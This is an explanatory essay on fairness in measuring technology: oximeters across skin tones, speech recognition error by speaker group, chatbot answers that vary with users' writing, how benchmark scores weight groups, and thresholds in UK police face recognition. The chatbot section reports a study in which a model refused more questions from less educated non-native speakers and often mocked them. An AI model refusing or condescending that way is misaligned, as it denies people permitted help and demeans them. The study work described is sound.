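These companies would have to pay for the larger studies, but some of their objections deserve an answer. A shortage of oximeters would hurt patients of every skin colour, and a gradual introduction would reduce that risk. The companies may well be right that 150 people is more than they need to calculate A_rms, but this objection is weaker because the agency also wants to compare three groups with each other, which takes many more people than calculating one overall figure.

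AdvaMed argues that if approval becomes too expensive, makers of cheap oximeters may sell them as "wellness" products for sport or flying, which need no FDA clearance, and shoppers may use them to monitor an illness anyway. A strict standard would then protect hospital patients but not people who buy their own devices. Accuracy already varies among oximeters on the market. The consumer group Public Citizen cites tests by the University of California, San Francisco, of 33 oximeters priced from $10 to $5,999, in which 13 failed the 2013 accuracy limits. Those failures could come from any kind of error, not only from errors related to skin tone.

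The draft asks manufacturers to make clear on the label whether they have tested a device across skin tones. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, also wanted a warning on any device known to be less accurate for some skin tones.

The agency has still not finished the guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so its publication depends on resources. Until then, the 2013 recommendations stay in place. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its new standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April. It requires more volunteers, a more even spread of skin tones, a lower A_rms and a measurement of how error differs with pigmentation. The FDA no longer has to wait for that standard, but it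 still has to decide whether to adopt the international test or ask for more.

Manufacturers have started to advertise accuracy on different skin tones. In July 2026 Philips received clearance for a new finger clip. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the clip has an A_rms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", which is well within the limit. But a hospital cannot tell from a single figure for everybody whether the clip reads higher on dark skin than on light skin.

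### Speech recognition

Software that turns speech into text has a standard measure much like A_rms. Word error rate compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words it replaced, left out or added:

Word error rate = (replaced + omitted + added words) / words in the correct transcript

If a doctor says "do not take the tablets before dinner" and the software writes "do take the tablets for dinner", it has omitted one word and replaced another. Two errors in seven words give an error rate of 29%. Every error counts equally, so omitting "not" raises the rate no more than omitting "the" would. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that the doctor didn't say.

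The rate also depends on who is speaking. For years researchers relied heavily on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading old books aloud. Readers hesitate less than people in conversation and mostly say complete sentences, so software can do very well on LibriSpeech and much worse on a phone call.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%. More than a fifth of the clips of Black speakers had an error rate of at least 50%, compared with fewer than 2% of the clips of white speakers.

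Such a gap could arise from differences in vocabulary and grammar or from differences in pronunciation. To find out which, Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, word for word. The gap was just as large, which suggests that pronunciation was the cause and that the companies had trained their software on too little speech by Black Americans. Region may explain some of the difference, however, because the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers came from North Carolina, Washington, DC, and New York State. All five companies have changed their software since, so these figures are not a guide to current products.

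Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, including Koenecke, say in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) that an earlier audit of face recognition directly inspired the 2020 study. They argue that speech researchers still tend to treat diversity as a property of data, to be achieved by collecting recordings from more accents, languages and age groups. A person's voice changes with age, illness and who they are talking to, and many people switch languages mid-conversation, so a speaker may sound unlike the people who represent their group in the test.

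When a person stutters, the correct transcript can depend on what it will be used for. If someone says "I I I want to book a table" and the software writes "I want to book a table", it has omitted two of the eight words. That is an error rate of 25% if the standard is a word-for-word transcript, but zero if the standard is what the speaker meant to say. A person dictating an email would probably prefer the second standard, while a speech therapist might need the first. Tests on recordings also leave out some failures. A voice assistant may mistake a long pause for the end of a request and cut the speaker off, but the error rate doesn't include this because the test plays each clip to the end.

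Pauses can cause transcription errors too. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of the transcripts produced by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, contained whole phrases that nobody had said. The share was 1.7% for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for the comparison group. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, and the invented phrases were more common in recordings with long silences. The difference between the groups is small, and the tests date from 2023. But an invented sentence in a medical record could do more damage than several misspelt words, and word error rate measures only how many words are wrong.

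Some people with disabilities speak by typing or selecting words for a synthetic voice to say. Most English voices have American or British accents, and Teleki and colleagues mention a Czech voice that had to be used for Lakota, a Native American language. Some non-binary users have had to adapt voices made for men or women. Testers can ask listeners whether a voice is clear, but the person using it may care more about whether it sounds like them. Some disabled people would choose a voice that sounds disabled. Teleki and colleagues say the field still has no accurate measure of how well a voice fits its user.

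### How people write to chatbots

It is often impossible to tell who a chatbot's test subjects are, because only the text of their questions remains. Many benchmark questions come from exams or researchers and have usually been edited into fluent standard English. Real users make spelling mistakes, leave out punctuation, write in a second language or take a while to get to the point. A good score on edited questions may be weak evidence of how the chatbot treats these users, or the man in the triage example who writes only that his arm feels heavy.

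Researchers can test this by keeping a question the same and changing only who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

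Answers tended to be less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker, and the drop was largest when both were true. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. An ordinary benchmark would not show these differences because it includes no user biographies.

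People rarely tell a chatbot about their schooling, so the experiment shows how models reacted to an explicit label. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, came closer to normal use by altering the writing itself. They added typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, uncertain phrasing or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. In other versions they changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then recommended whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or have further tests.

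The altered messages made the models about 7 to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their symptoms at home. A chatbot that gave this advice to 300 of 1,000 patients who wrote neatly would give it to about 324 if they wrote carelessly. Dramatic language had the largest effect. The models also made more mistakes about women than about men, even when responding to some messages from which the researchers had removed explicit signs of gender.

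Writing style sometimes carries medical information, but this doesn't justify the models' shift towards less caution. Sudden confusion in someone's writing can be a sign of a stroke, and a doctor might rightly take a frightened message more seriously than a calm one, but these are reasons for more caution. An extra space between two words has no bearing on whether a patient needs an examination.

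Developers have since replaced all the models in both experiments with much more capable ones, so the percentages should not be applied to the newer models. A more capable model may handle spelling mistakes easily. It may also be better at guessing a user's education from a few sentences, which would help it explain things clearly but could lead it to talk down to people. Overall accuracy on edited questions does not show which of these happens.

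Checking a new model this way is far cheaper than testing an oximeter on 150 people, because a developer can rewrite the questions in an existing benchmark and run it again. But the rewritten questions have to be realistic. A program that adds random typos doesn't reproduce how a Vietnamese speaker writes English, and a language model prompted to write like someone with little schooling may produce a caricature. Messages from actual users, collected with their consent, would be better, but someone would have to work out the right answer to each one.

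## How an average score weighs different groups

Suppose a developer builds a test from 1,000 real messages, 900 from people in group A and 100 from people in group B. System X handles 95% of group A's messages correctly and 60% of group B's. System Y handles 91% of group A's correctly and 85% of group B's. If the developer publishes only one number for each system, which system ranks first depends on how the developer combines the two groups' results.

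| Rule | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Σ p_g × s_g | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Equal-group average | (1/G) × Σ s_g | 77.5 | 88 |
| Worst-group score | lowest s_g | 60 | 85 |

Here s_g is the score for group g, p_g is the group's share of the test items, and G is the number of groups. X wins on the plain average because it gets 915 items right and Y gets 904, but Y wins under both other rules.

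Each rule resembles a view in ethics. The plain average is closest to utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by its total benefit, however unevenly that benefit is shared. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) observes that benchmarks generally rank systems by their mean score and so follow "unspoken utilitarian principles". But a plain average counts test items rather than people, so it can favor a system that brings people less total benefit. X is 4 points better for group A and Y is 25 points better for group B, so the systems tie when group B has a weight of 4/29, or about 14%. If group B supplies 10% of the items but 30% of the users, the plain average favors X, while a utilitarian should prefer Y.

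The equal-group average fits the view that groups have equal standing whatever their size. In this test, one item from group B counts as much as nine from group A. The result then depends on how the test's makers define the groups. If they split group A into seven smaller groups with the same scores, group B becomes one of eight, its weight falls to 12.5% and X wins again.

The worst-group score gives priority to the worst off, an idea best known from the political philosopher John Rawls. It is an extreme version because it ignores everyone else. A system that scored 61 for both groups would beat X, although group A would lose 34 points and group B would gain only one. Philosophers called prioritarians hold a milder view, that benefits to the worse off count for more but everyone's benefits count. With three or more groups, two systems can have the same worst-group score but treat the other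 groups very differently. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) deals with this by then comparing the next-worst group.

Worst-group scores are also sensitive to chance. If a system is truly 85% accurate for each of 20 groups and the test has 100 items per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 78%, and a developer could spend months trying to fix a gap that is only due to chance.

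### Counting speakers or counting languages

The choice between weighting people equally and weighting groups equally matters a great deal for languages, whose numbers of speakers differ enormously. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put both options into one formula. They estimate the demand for a technology in language l as

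d_l = n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

where n_l is the number of speakers and τ is a number between 0 and 1. If τ is 1, a language counts in proportion to its speakers. If τ is 0, all languages count the same. The global score is then

M_τ = Σ d_l × u_l

where u_l, the utility, is the system's performance in that language divided by the best possible performance. If nobody knows the best possible performance, Blasi and colleagues divide by the best result in any language.

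Take three languages with 1,000 million, 100 million and 1 million speakers, and utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2:

- With τ = 1, the score is (1,000 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 1,101, or about 0.87.
- With τ = 0, it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.57.
- With τ = 0.5, it is about 0.81.

The same technology can therefore look nearly finished or barely half finished. The exponent also changes what a developer should work on. With τ = 1, raising the largest language from 0.9 to 0.95 adds about 0.045 to the score, while raising the smallest from 0.2 to 0.9 adds less than 0.001. With τ = 0, the same improvements add 0.02 for the largest language and 0.23 for the smallest.

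When Blasi and colleagues applied the formula to published results, a τ of 1 put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish among the priorities, though existing technology generally served them well. Intermediate values favoured large but neglected languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Kurdish, and values near 0 favoured languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. In practice, the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

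Blasi and colleagues leave the choice of τ to whoever uses the formula. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, sets τ to 1 because its aim is "people-centric". This is a natural choice if every speaker should count equally. Justifying a lower value requires another principle, for example that even a small community is owed usable tools in its own language.

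The formula also assumes that utility rises in proportion to test performance, a simplification that Blasi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a translation system whose score improves from 0.2 to 0.3 may still be useless to everyone.

*GlobalBench* (2023) reports a Gini coefficient alongside the global score to show how evenly performance is spread across languages. For the three languages above, the coefficient is about 0.27. It would improve to 0, which means perfectly even performance, if the scores for the two larger languages fell to 0.2, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how good the performance is.

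### Costs and stated preferences

All these rules combine accuracy scores, but people who use a system also care about its price and speed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* that leaderboards ignore both. A model can rank first and still be worthless to someone who cannot afford to run it, which hurts people with few resources most.

Leaderboards also give developers little reason to build a light model with modest accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81% and the best model scores 92%. Some users would be happy with a light model that scores 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard. They acknowledge that developers make some smaller models anyway because users want them. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than the original model and kept 97% of its language ability.

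Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose requiring developers to report costs and letting each user re-rank the models by choosing weights. Suppose model X scores 91.5 for accuracy and costs 3 cents per answer, while model Y scores 90.4 and costs 1 cent. A charity that would give up one point of accuracy to save a cent per answer should choose Y, since 90.4 − 1 is more than 91.5 − 3. A hospital that would give up only a fifth of a point should choose X. They also want leaderboards to report the score of the worst-off group, so that developers have a reason to improve it.

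Adjustable weights help the people who choose a system, but the hospital's patients do not choose one, and they may care more about missed emergencies than about cents per answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest estimating preferences by asking people what they would pay for a faster model, which gives more influence to people with more money.

Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes surveying everyone with a stake in the system. The method is conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to find out how much buyers value each feature of a product. Participants compare imaginary systems that differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, speed and clarity, and their choices show which differences matter to them. From the answers, Waggoner calculates a weight w_hk that stakeholder group h places on metric k. The benchmark's final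 weight for the metric is

w_k = Σ (a_h × w_hk) / Σ a_h

where a_h is the importance of group h. Waggoner suggests that a_h could reflect a group's population or its institutional priority, but does not say who should decide.

That decision can determine whether X or Y wins. Suppose the two metrics are accuracy for group A and accuracy for group B. Members of group A put 5% of the weight on accuracy for group B, and members of group B put 50% on it. If a_h is proportional to population and group A is nine times as large as group B, accuracy for group B gets a final weight of 9.5% and X wins. If the two groups have equal importance, the weight is 27.5% and Y wins. The benchmark's makers know from the survey what each group wants, but they still have to choose whether to weight the groups by population or equally.

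Smaller technical choices also affect the weights. For example, Waggoner adds up the value people place on each level of a metric, so a metric can gain weight only because the survey divides it into more levels. The framework is entirely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that such surveys would produce a better benchmark.

### Treating tasks as voters

Averages work badly when tasks have different scales. If models' scores range from 20 to 90 on one task and from 88 to 90 on another, the first task largely determines how the models rank on the average. Accuracy and response time cannot sensibly be added without a rate for converting one into the other. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using only the models' ranking on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks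 are voters and the models are candidates.

Rankings omit the size of the differences between scores. When X scores 4 points higher than Y on group A's items, and Y scores 25 points higher than X on group B's, each ranks first for one group, and the two rankings count equally.

With three or more models there is a deeper difficulty. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

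- It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the outcome.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show that a majority vote among metrics can fail to produce a winner. Their example uses HELM's MMLU results for older models, compared on accuracy, speed and length of output. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model therefore loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics. Searching through combinations of models and metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

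Counting each model's wins against all the others removes the circles but breaks Arrow's last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Original ranking | Ranking with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 have ten wins each. Then someone adds model 4, and model 2 beats it on all nine tasks while model 1 beats it on six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although the order of models 1 and 2 is the same as before on every task. In HELM's MMLU results, Gordienko and colleagues found cases in 44 of the 57 subjects where adding a model reversed the order of two others.

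Rankings also depend on the voting rule. When Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the systems on SuperGLUE, three of five voting rules put a different system first than the average did. On its predecessor, GLUE, the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places. Rofin and colleagues also weighted tasks by group. If three tasks test one ability and two test another, each of the three gets a third of a vote and each of the two gets half, so a benchmark's makers cannot favour an ability just by adding more tests of it. Grouping tasks by language in the same way would give ten English tasks the same total weight as a single Swahili task.

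Zhang and Hardt measured how much the overall rankings on 18 benchmarks moved after changes that should not matter, such as adding weak models or random label errors. Rankings moved more on benchmarks where the order of models differed more from task to task. Adding tasks that represent groups best served by different models therefore makes a benchmark's content fairer but its overall ranking less reliable.

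Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle any possible set of votes, but real metrics often agree, so the theorem does not make every ranking arbitrary. Gordienko and colleagues checked nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94%. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting is guaranteed to give a consistent ranking if the models can be placed in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Where no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one, and publishing a shortlist if there is none.

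A shortlist of models can also be chosen to suit different kinds of user. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, which 60% of users rank in alphabetical order and the other 40% rank in reverse. A Bradley–Terry ranking in the style of Chatbot Arena puts a, b and c at the top, the three models the minority likes least. A different population, in which each person's favourite is a, b or c, could produce the same results in every pairwise contest, so the vote totals alone cannot show that 40% of users have been left out.

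Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for a top list of k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer some excluded model to everything on the list. With a top three the limit is a third, so model f has to move up. The rule protects groups that nobody has identified or labelled, which is useful when little is known about a leaderboard's voters. It does less for small groups, since a group that makes up 10% of users has no guarantee until the list has more than ten places. Haghtalab and colleagues' method is proven only to stay within about 16 times the limit, which guarantees nothing for a top ten, but it did better than that in experiments based on Arena data.

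### Levelling down

Some fairness targets are based only on the gap between groups' scores, not on how high the scores are. X has a gap of 35 points and Y has a gap of 6. A system Z that scored 60 for both groups would have no gap, but it would be no better than X for group B and much worse for group A. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality is all that matters, making some people worse off counts as an improvement even when nobody gains.

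Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common fairness methods do this in practice. They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The software then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

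This can happen without anyone intending it. Fairness methods are usually designed to close the gap while losing as little overall accuracy as possible, and changing uncertain predictions in both groups loses the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's results. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods made the system miss more cases, on average, in every group.

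Levelling down can sometimes be defended. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Levelling down may also be necessary when a resource is limited, as when a college moves sports funding from men's teams to women's. But Mittelstadt and colleagues think these defences rarely apply to software, because detecting one patient's cancer does not normally reduce another patient's chance of a correct diagnosis.

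The objection is weaker against the worst-group score, because Z scores 60 on that rule and loses to Y, which scores 85. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that the system with the best possible worst-group score gives every group at least as high a score as any system that scores all groups equally. This is because an equal system's shared score is also its worst-group score. But a system that scored 85 for both groups would tie with Y, even though group A would lose 6 points with no gain for the other group.

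Benchmark makers can require absolute scores for every group as well as equality between groups, so that nobody can close a gap by lowering the better-off group's score. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum level that each group must reach. When they tested this on census data, raising the minimum rate of positive decisions brought women up to the men's rate without lowering the men's. It also reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary methods of equalising the groups did. To prevent the same problem, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group.

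Anyone setting a minimum still has to choose sensibly what to measure. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes that "levelling up" does not specify what has to be above the minimum. If the requirement covers only the share of cancers detected, software can meet it by sending every patient for a scan. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) warns that unnecessary medical tests can be dangerous, so the requirement would also need to limit false alarms.

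Diana and colleagues describe a compromise between the average and the worst group. They choose the system with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error below a set limit. For X and Y, this means removing any system that scores below the minimum for any group, then choosing the one with the higher plain average. Raising the minimum from 60 to 61 changes the choice from X to Y.

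## Where the pass mark is set: the case of face recognition

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the minimum score for the software to report a match. The software can falsely match photographs of two different people or miss a match between two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones.

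Which error is worse depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner types a code, but a false match unlocks the phone for a stranger. In a police search, a false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person, and a missed match can leave a crime unsolved.

### One threshold, different error rates

Even if everyone faces the same threshold, the risk of a false match can differ between groups. Suppose that photographs of two different people from group A score 0.30 on average, and photographs of two different people from group B score 0.35. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.70, the software falsely matches about 3 pairs in 100,000 from group A and 23 in 100,000 from group B. Group B's rate is about seven times as high, despite the small difference in averages, because only the far end of each curve lies above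 the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the rates are 2.3% and 6.7%, a ratio of about three. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false matches in both groups but can increase the ratio between their rates.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on the US standards institute's face recognition tests, says one reason false match rates differ between demographic groups may be that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, whereas missed matches depend much more on image quality, for example on whether the lighting suits dark skin or the camera is at the right height for a very short person. Better cameras would therefore help with missed matches but would not remove the differences in false matches.

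Searching a database creates more chances for error. If the software compares one photograph with 10,000 others from the same group, the rates above give at least one false match in about 27% of searches for group A and 90% for group B. NIST cautions that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so such software needs its own tests.

### From *Gender Shades* to NIST's tables

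Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made differences in the accuracy of face analysis between groups widely known. The study tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These differences could easily have gone unnoticed on two existing face benchmarks, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A follow-up audit the next year by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women.

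NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects tested how well algorithms match two photographs of a face, which is a different task from classifying a face. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used more than 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which is consistent with training data affecting the rates.

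To compare algorithms in its current tables, NIST sets each one's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, 3 in 100,000 comparisons. Each comparison uses good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST then calculates the false match rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest.

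A very accurate algorithm can still have a much higher false positive rate for one group than for another. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure that the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio alone does not show how common those errors were. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800.

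The worst-to-best ratio also leaves out every group in between. Suppose one algorithm's false match rates for four equally large groups are 1, 1, 1 and 9 per 100,000, and another's are 1, 9, 9 and 9. Both have a ratio of nine, though the second gives three groups the high rate. NIST also reports a Gini coefficient, which it describes as the average difference between groups divided by the average rate. It is 1.33 for the first algorithm and 0.57 for the second (the usual formula for incomes halves the result). The second algorithm scores better on this measure because its rates differ less relative to their average, even though more people face the high rate.

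### The test of the UK police system

British police forces search a shared database of about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns a list of possible matches. The Home Office (the UK interior ministry) commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the search algorithm, made by the company Cognitec.

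The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They included 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 White women and 86 White men. The remaining 24 people were of mixed or other ethnicity. To make a realistic database, the laboratory added about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of the six main groups.

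In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of them. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. The laboratory's results at five thresholds were as follows, in percentages of searches:

| Threshold | Correct identifications | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
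|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a pass mark of 0.80, the false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 9.9% for Black women. Even the figure for Black people is misleading, because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

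Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software missed volunteers from some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%, although they had produced few false positives at 0.80.

On these photographs, the intermediate threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Compared with 0.80, it cut false positives by more than 90% and lowered the rate of correct identifications by only 1.6 percentage points. Police could also use a different threshold for each group. A threshold of 0.80 for White women would find 98.6% of true matches with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a threshold of 0.85 for Black women would find 98.0% with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But police would then be treating people differently by race, which would need a legal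 justification, and they would have to decide which threshold applied to someone of mixed ethnicity.

### What 60 Black women can establish

Sixty women are enough to show that the problem is real, because the difference between Black women and Black men at 0.80 was far too large to be due to chance. But the 9.9% figure is imprecise. Given the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points, the true rate for such volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The 60 women account for roughly 590 searches, but several photographs of the same woman are likely to resemble the same stranger, so taking more pictures of her adds much less information than recruiting another woman.

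The comparison with White women is even less precise. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that at certain settings, false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women. The rate for White women at the 0.80 setting was 0.1%, with a standard error of the same size, as would happen if one volunteer had produced all the false positives. A false positive for one more volunteer could have roughly halved the ratio. The evidence for a large gap is strong, but the figure of 100 is only a rough estimate.

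Sixty people cannot represent all Black women either. If they were split evenly among the laboratory's four age groups, each group would have 15, too few to measure the rate for, say, older Black women. The ethnic category also combines women of Caribbean and African descent.

The test also differed from police searches in other ways. Most of its photographs were sharp and well framed, whereas a security camera may capture a blurred face from above. The police database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. It probably has a different demographic mix too. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites, Black women account for about 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. If custody photographs follow the same pattern, the police hold around 190,000 pictures of Black women and 13 million of White men,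 compared with about 30,000 of each in the test. False positives could then be more common for everyone, and the gap between Black women and White men smaller.

### Three meanings of "equitable"

The laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its performance does not vary between groups.
- Its performance varies, but not by a statistically significant amount.
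- Its performance varies, but the variation has no real consequence for the people concerned.

Under the first condition, 0.90 is equitable for false positives, since there were none, but not for correct identifications. Finding no false positives in 590 searches for Black women is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%, or somewhat more because the searches include repeated photographs of the same people.

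The second condition makes it easier for a system to pass a small test, because fewer volunteers make it harder to tell a real difference from chance, as the National Physical Laboratory acknowledges. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for Black men and White people, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. A test of 4,000 people might lead to a different verdict on the same software.

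The third condition comes closest to what matters to the public, but it requires a judgement about consequences. An extra name on a list may be harmless if a careful officer rejects it in seconds, but it is serious if another officer goes to the person's home. The laboratory tested the algorithm without the officers' checks, so its results cannot show which outcome is typical.

### Who bears a false match

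A false match puts a lookalike in the custody database at risk. The person in the submitted picture loses nothing and may even benefit if the police pursue someone else. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so suspicion usually falls on another member of that group. People the police have never photographed in custody cannot be falsely matched in this system.

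This differs from live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people and the person in front of the camera bears the consequences of an error. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, told Wilding and Boffey that police detained him for 30 minutes after such cameras misidentified him.

The risk also depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory gave each of the six groups an equal share of searches and used a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men were 4%. When it weighted the searches to match each group's share of arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concludes that who is searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. But Black women's 9% was still about nine times their share of arrests, and Asian men made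 up 27% of the false candidates but only 7% of arrests.

### The threshold that lasted a month

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing policy across the UK, learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, the NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

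At roughly the current rate of 25,000 searches a month, that change would cut the number returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. If the threshold had risen from 0.80 to 0.90 and the police photographs had been as clear as the laboratory's, at most about seven in every 100 searches would have lost a true match. Most of the 42 in every 100 that no longer returned anyone would then have previously returned only the wrong people. But true matches score lower when a photograph is poor, so police probably lost more of them. Following up a few hundred of the affected searches could have shown whether forces were losing suspects or mostly false leads.

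The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's report states that the operational setting returns the true match in over 99% of searches when there is one to find. In the laboratory's table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is around 10% or more. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

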